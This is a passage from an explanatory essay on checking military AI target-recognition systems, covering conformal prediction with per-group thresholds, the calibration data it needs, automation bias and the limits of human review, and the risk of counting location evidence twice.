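Conformal prediction is a more careful method, which replaces a single answer with a list of possible labels. In a simple version, it works as follows:

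1. The team runs the trained model on a separate calibration set with known labels. For each image, the score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true label.
2. It chooses a threshold that about 90% of these scores do not exceed.
3. For each new image, it lists every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

The list should then contain the true label about 90% of the time, provided the new images resemble the calibration images. If the list has exactly one label, the system can give that label. Otherwise, it can refer the image to a person.

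The 90% is an average, so a small group can do much worse. If a group makes up 2.5% of the images and its lists are right only 51% of the time, the overall figure still reaches 90% when the lists for everything else are right 91% of the time:

0.975 × 91 + 0.025 × 51 = 90%

Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, found almost exactly this on Waterbirds. With an ordinary classifier built on CLIP's features, the lists contained the right label for 89% of all test images but only 51% of waterbirds on land. Setting a separate threshold for each combination of bird and background, without retraining the model, raised the figure for the worst group to 85%.

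Across eight combinations of model and dataset, the choice of threshold mattered more than the training method. The worst group's result varied by up to 36 points between training methods with one shared threshold, but by at most 2.4 points with separate thresholds. Using separate thresholds requires knowing the background of each new image, but Octadion and colleagues found that a simple program could usually predict it well enough.

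Separate thresholds improve the results partly by listing both "waterbird" and "landbird" more often, since a list with both labels always includes the right one. They do not make the model better at recognising birds. In the Waterbirds example, the average list for the worst group grew from 1.08 labels to 1.28. In military use, the equivalent would be more lists such as "tank or truck", which reflect the model's uncertainty but may give a reviewer a lot more work.

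A more serious limit is that each group needs its own calibration images. With n images and a 90% target, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

k = 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up

With eight images, k is 9, but there is no ninth score, so the only safe list contains every label. The minimum is nine images for a 90% target and 99 for a 99% target. Near-duplicate chips of one parked vehicle would not count as separate images. If a team has no images of tanks in snow, it can't set a threshold for them.

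Octadion and colleagues changed how common each group was in the test, but not what the images within a group looked like. Their results therefore don't show that separate thresholds would protect a system on new terrain. Until a team has tested the system on that terrain, it may be safer to refer every vehicle there to a person, whatever the system's confidence score.

### What a human reviewer can catch

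Human review helps most when the reviewer makes different mistakes from the network. Suppose a network mislabels 20% of vehicles. If a reviewer catches four in five of those errors, 4% of the vehicles remain mislabeled. If the same image misleads both and the reviewer catches only one error in five, 16% remain mislabeled.

A reviewer who sees only the chip may not catch the system's errors. In a photograph, the surroundings can lead a person to the same wrong answer as the network. In a radar chip, the pattern of the clutter probably won't mislead a person, but the person may not be able to identify the vehicle independently and so may accept the label on the screen. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems warns that people find machine errors hard to anticipate or diagnose. It lists automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, among the things to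 measure.

Speed makes this worse. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, quotes an officer who described agreeing with Maven's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson reports that adding language models raised the number of targets the system could process in a day from about 1,000 to 5,000, while the ability to cross-check them is eroding.

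Human review can also fail to catch missed targets. In the scenario Zhang and colleagues analysed, people check only the objects the AI has detected. If a network overlooks launchers because they are in unusual places, no reviewer will see them. Regularly checking a random sample of images in which the system found nothing would reveal some of these errors.

Reviewers are more useful when they can see evidence beyond the image chip. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes an interface that puts drone video, radar, intercepted signals and other sources on one map, where analysts also check the AI's labels. A second sensor can reveal a mistake that reviewers cannot see in the chip, as long as its label does not come from the first sensor's result. Testers could measure this benefit by planting known errors and comparing reviewers who see only the chip with reviewers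 who see all the sources. Some reviewers should also identify the vehicle before they see the machine's answer.

A correctly identified target may still be unlawful to strike, so other evidence also matters. A strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 killed more than 170 people, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* links the strike to failures in ageing databases, not to a misread image. It also reports a proposal to compare targets automatically with public maps and send any discrepancies to a person.

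Pierson argues that US agencies rely too much on manual review, since no workforce can examine all the imagery, and that they often hold AI to a higher standard than people. A Maven team member made a similar point to Manson, claiming that an algorithm would not have taken the shot in a 2011 friendly-fire incident. A fair test therefore needs to measure how well people do on the same scenes. The Maven team lacked that baseline when it tried to judge its early algorithms. But people and machines may fail in different scenes, so equal average scores wouldn't show that one can safely replace the other.

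### Context as evidence

The strongest objection to removing the background is that the classifier loses useful information. Good analysts use the background because tracks leading into a wood, a known missile base nearby or a convoy on a military road can help to identify an unclear vehicle.

This is a good argument for using context, but not for hiding it inside a vehicle classifier. Suppose a vehicle's appearance fits a launcher and a lorry equally well, and launchers are four times as common as lorries at that location. The odds of a launcher are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If the classifier used the location to reach 80%, an analyst who thinks that figure comes from the vehicle's appearance alone may count the location again. That raises the odds to 16 to 1, a probability of 94%, without any new evidence.

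To avoid this error, one program can assess the vehicle alone, and the analyst or a second program can then factor in its location as a separate, visible step. Testers can check the first program by swapping image backgrounds, and can separately check whether location is still reliable evidence in the current war. Separation is harder with radar because the vehicle's shadow and some echoes from the ground also carry information about the vehicle.

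Identifying a target can also depend almost entirely on context. Manson told Bateman that some US planners would accept less accurate algorithms in a war at sea because, they argue, civilian ships would have had time to leave a declared combat area. The system would then only need to detect that something was there. Testing its image recognition could not show whether that was safe, because the main risk would be a fishing boat that had not left.
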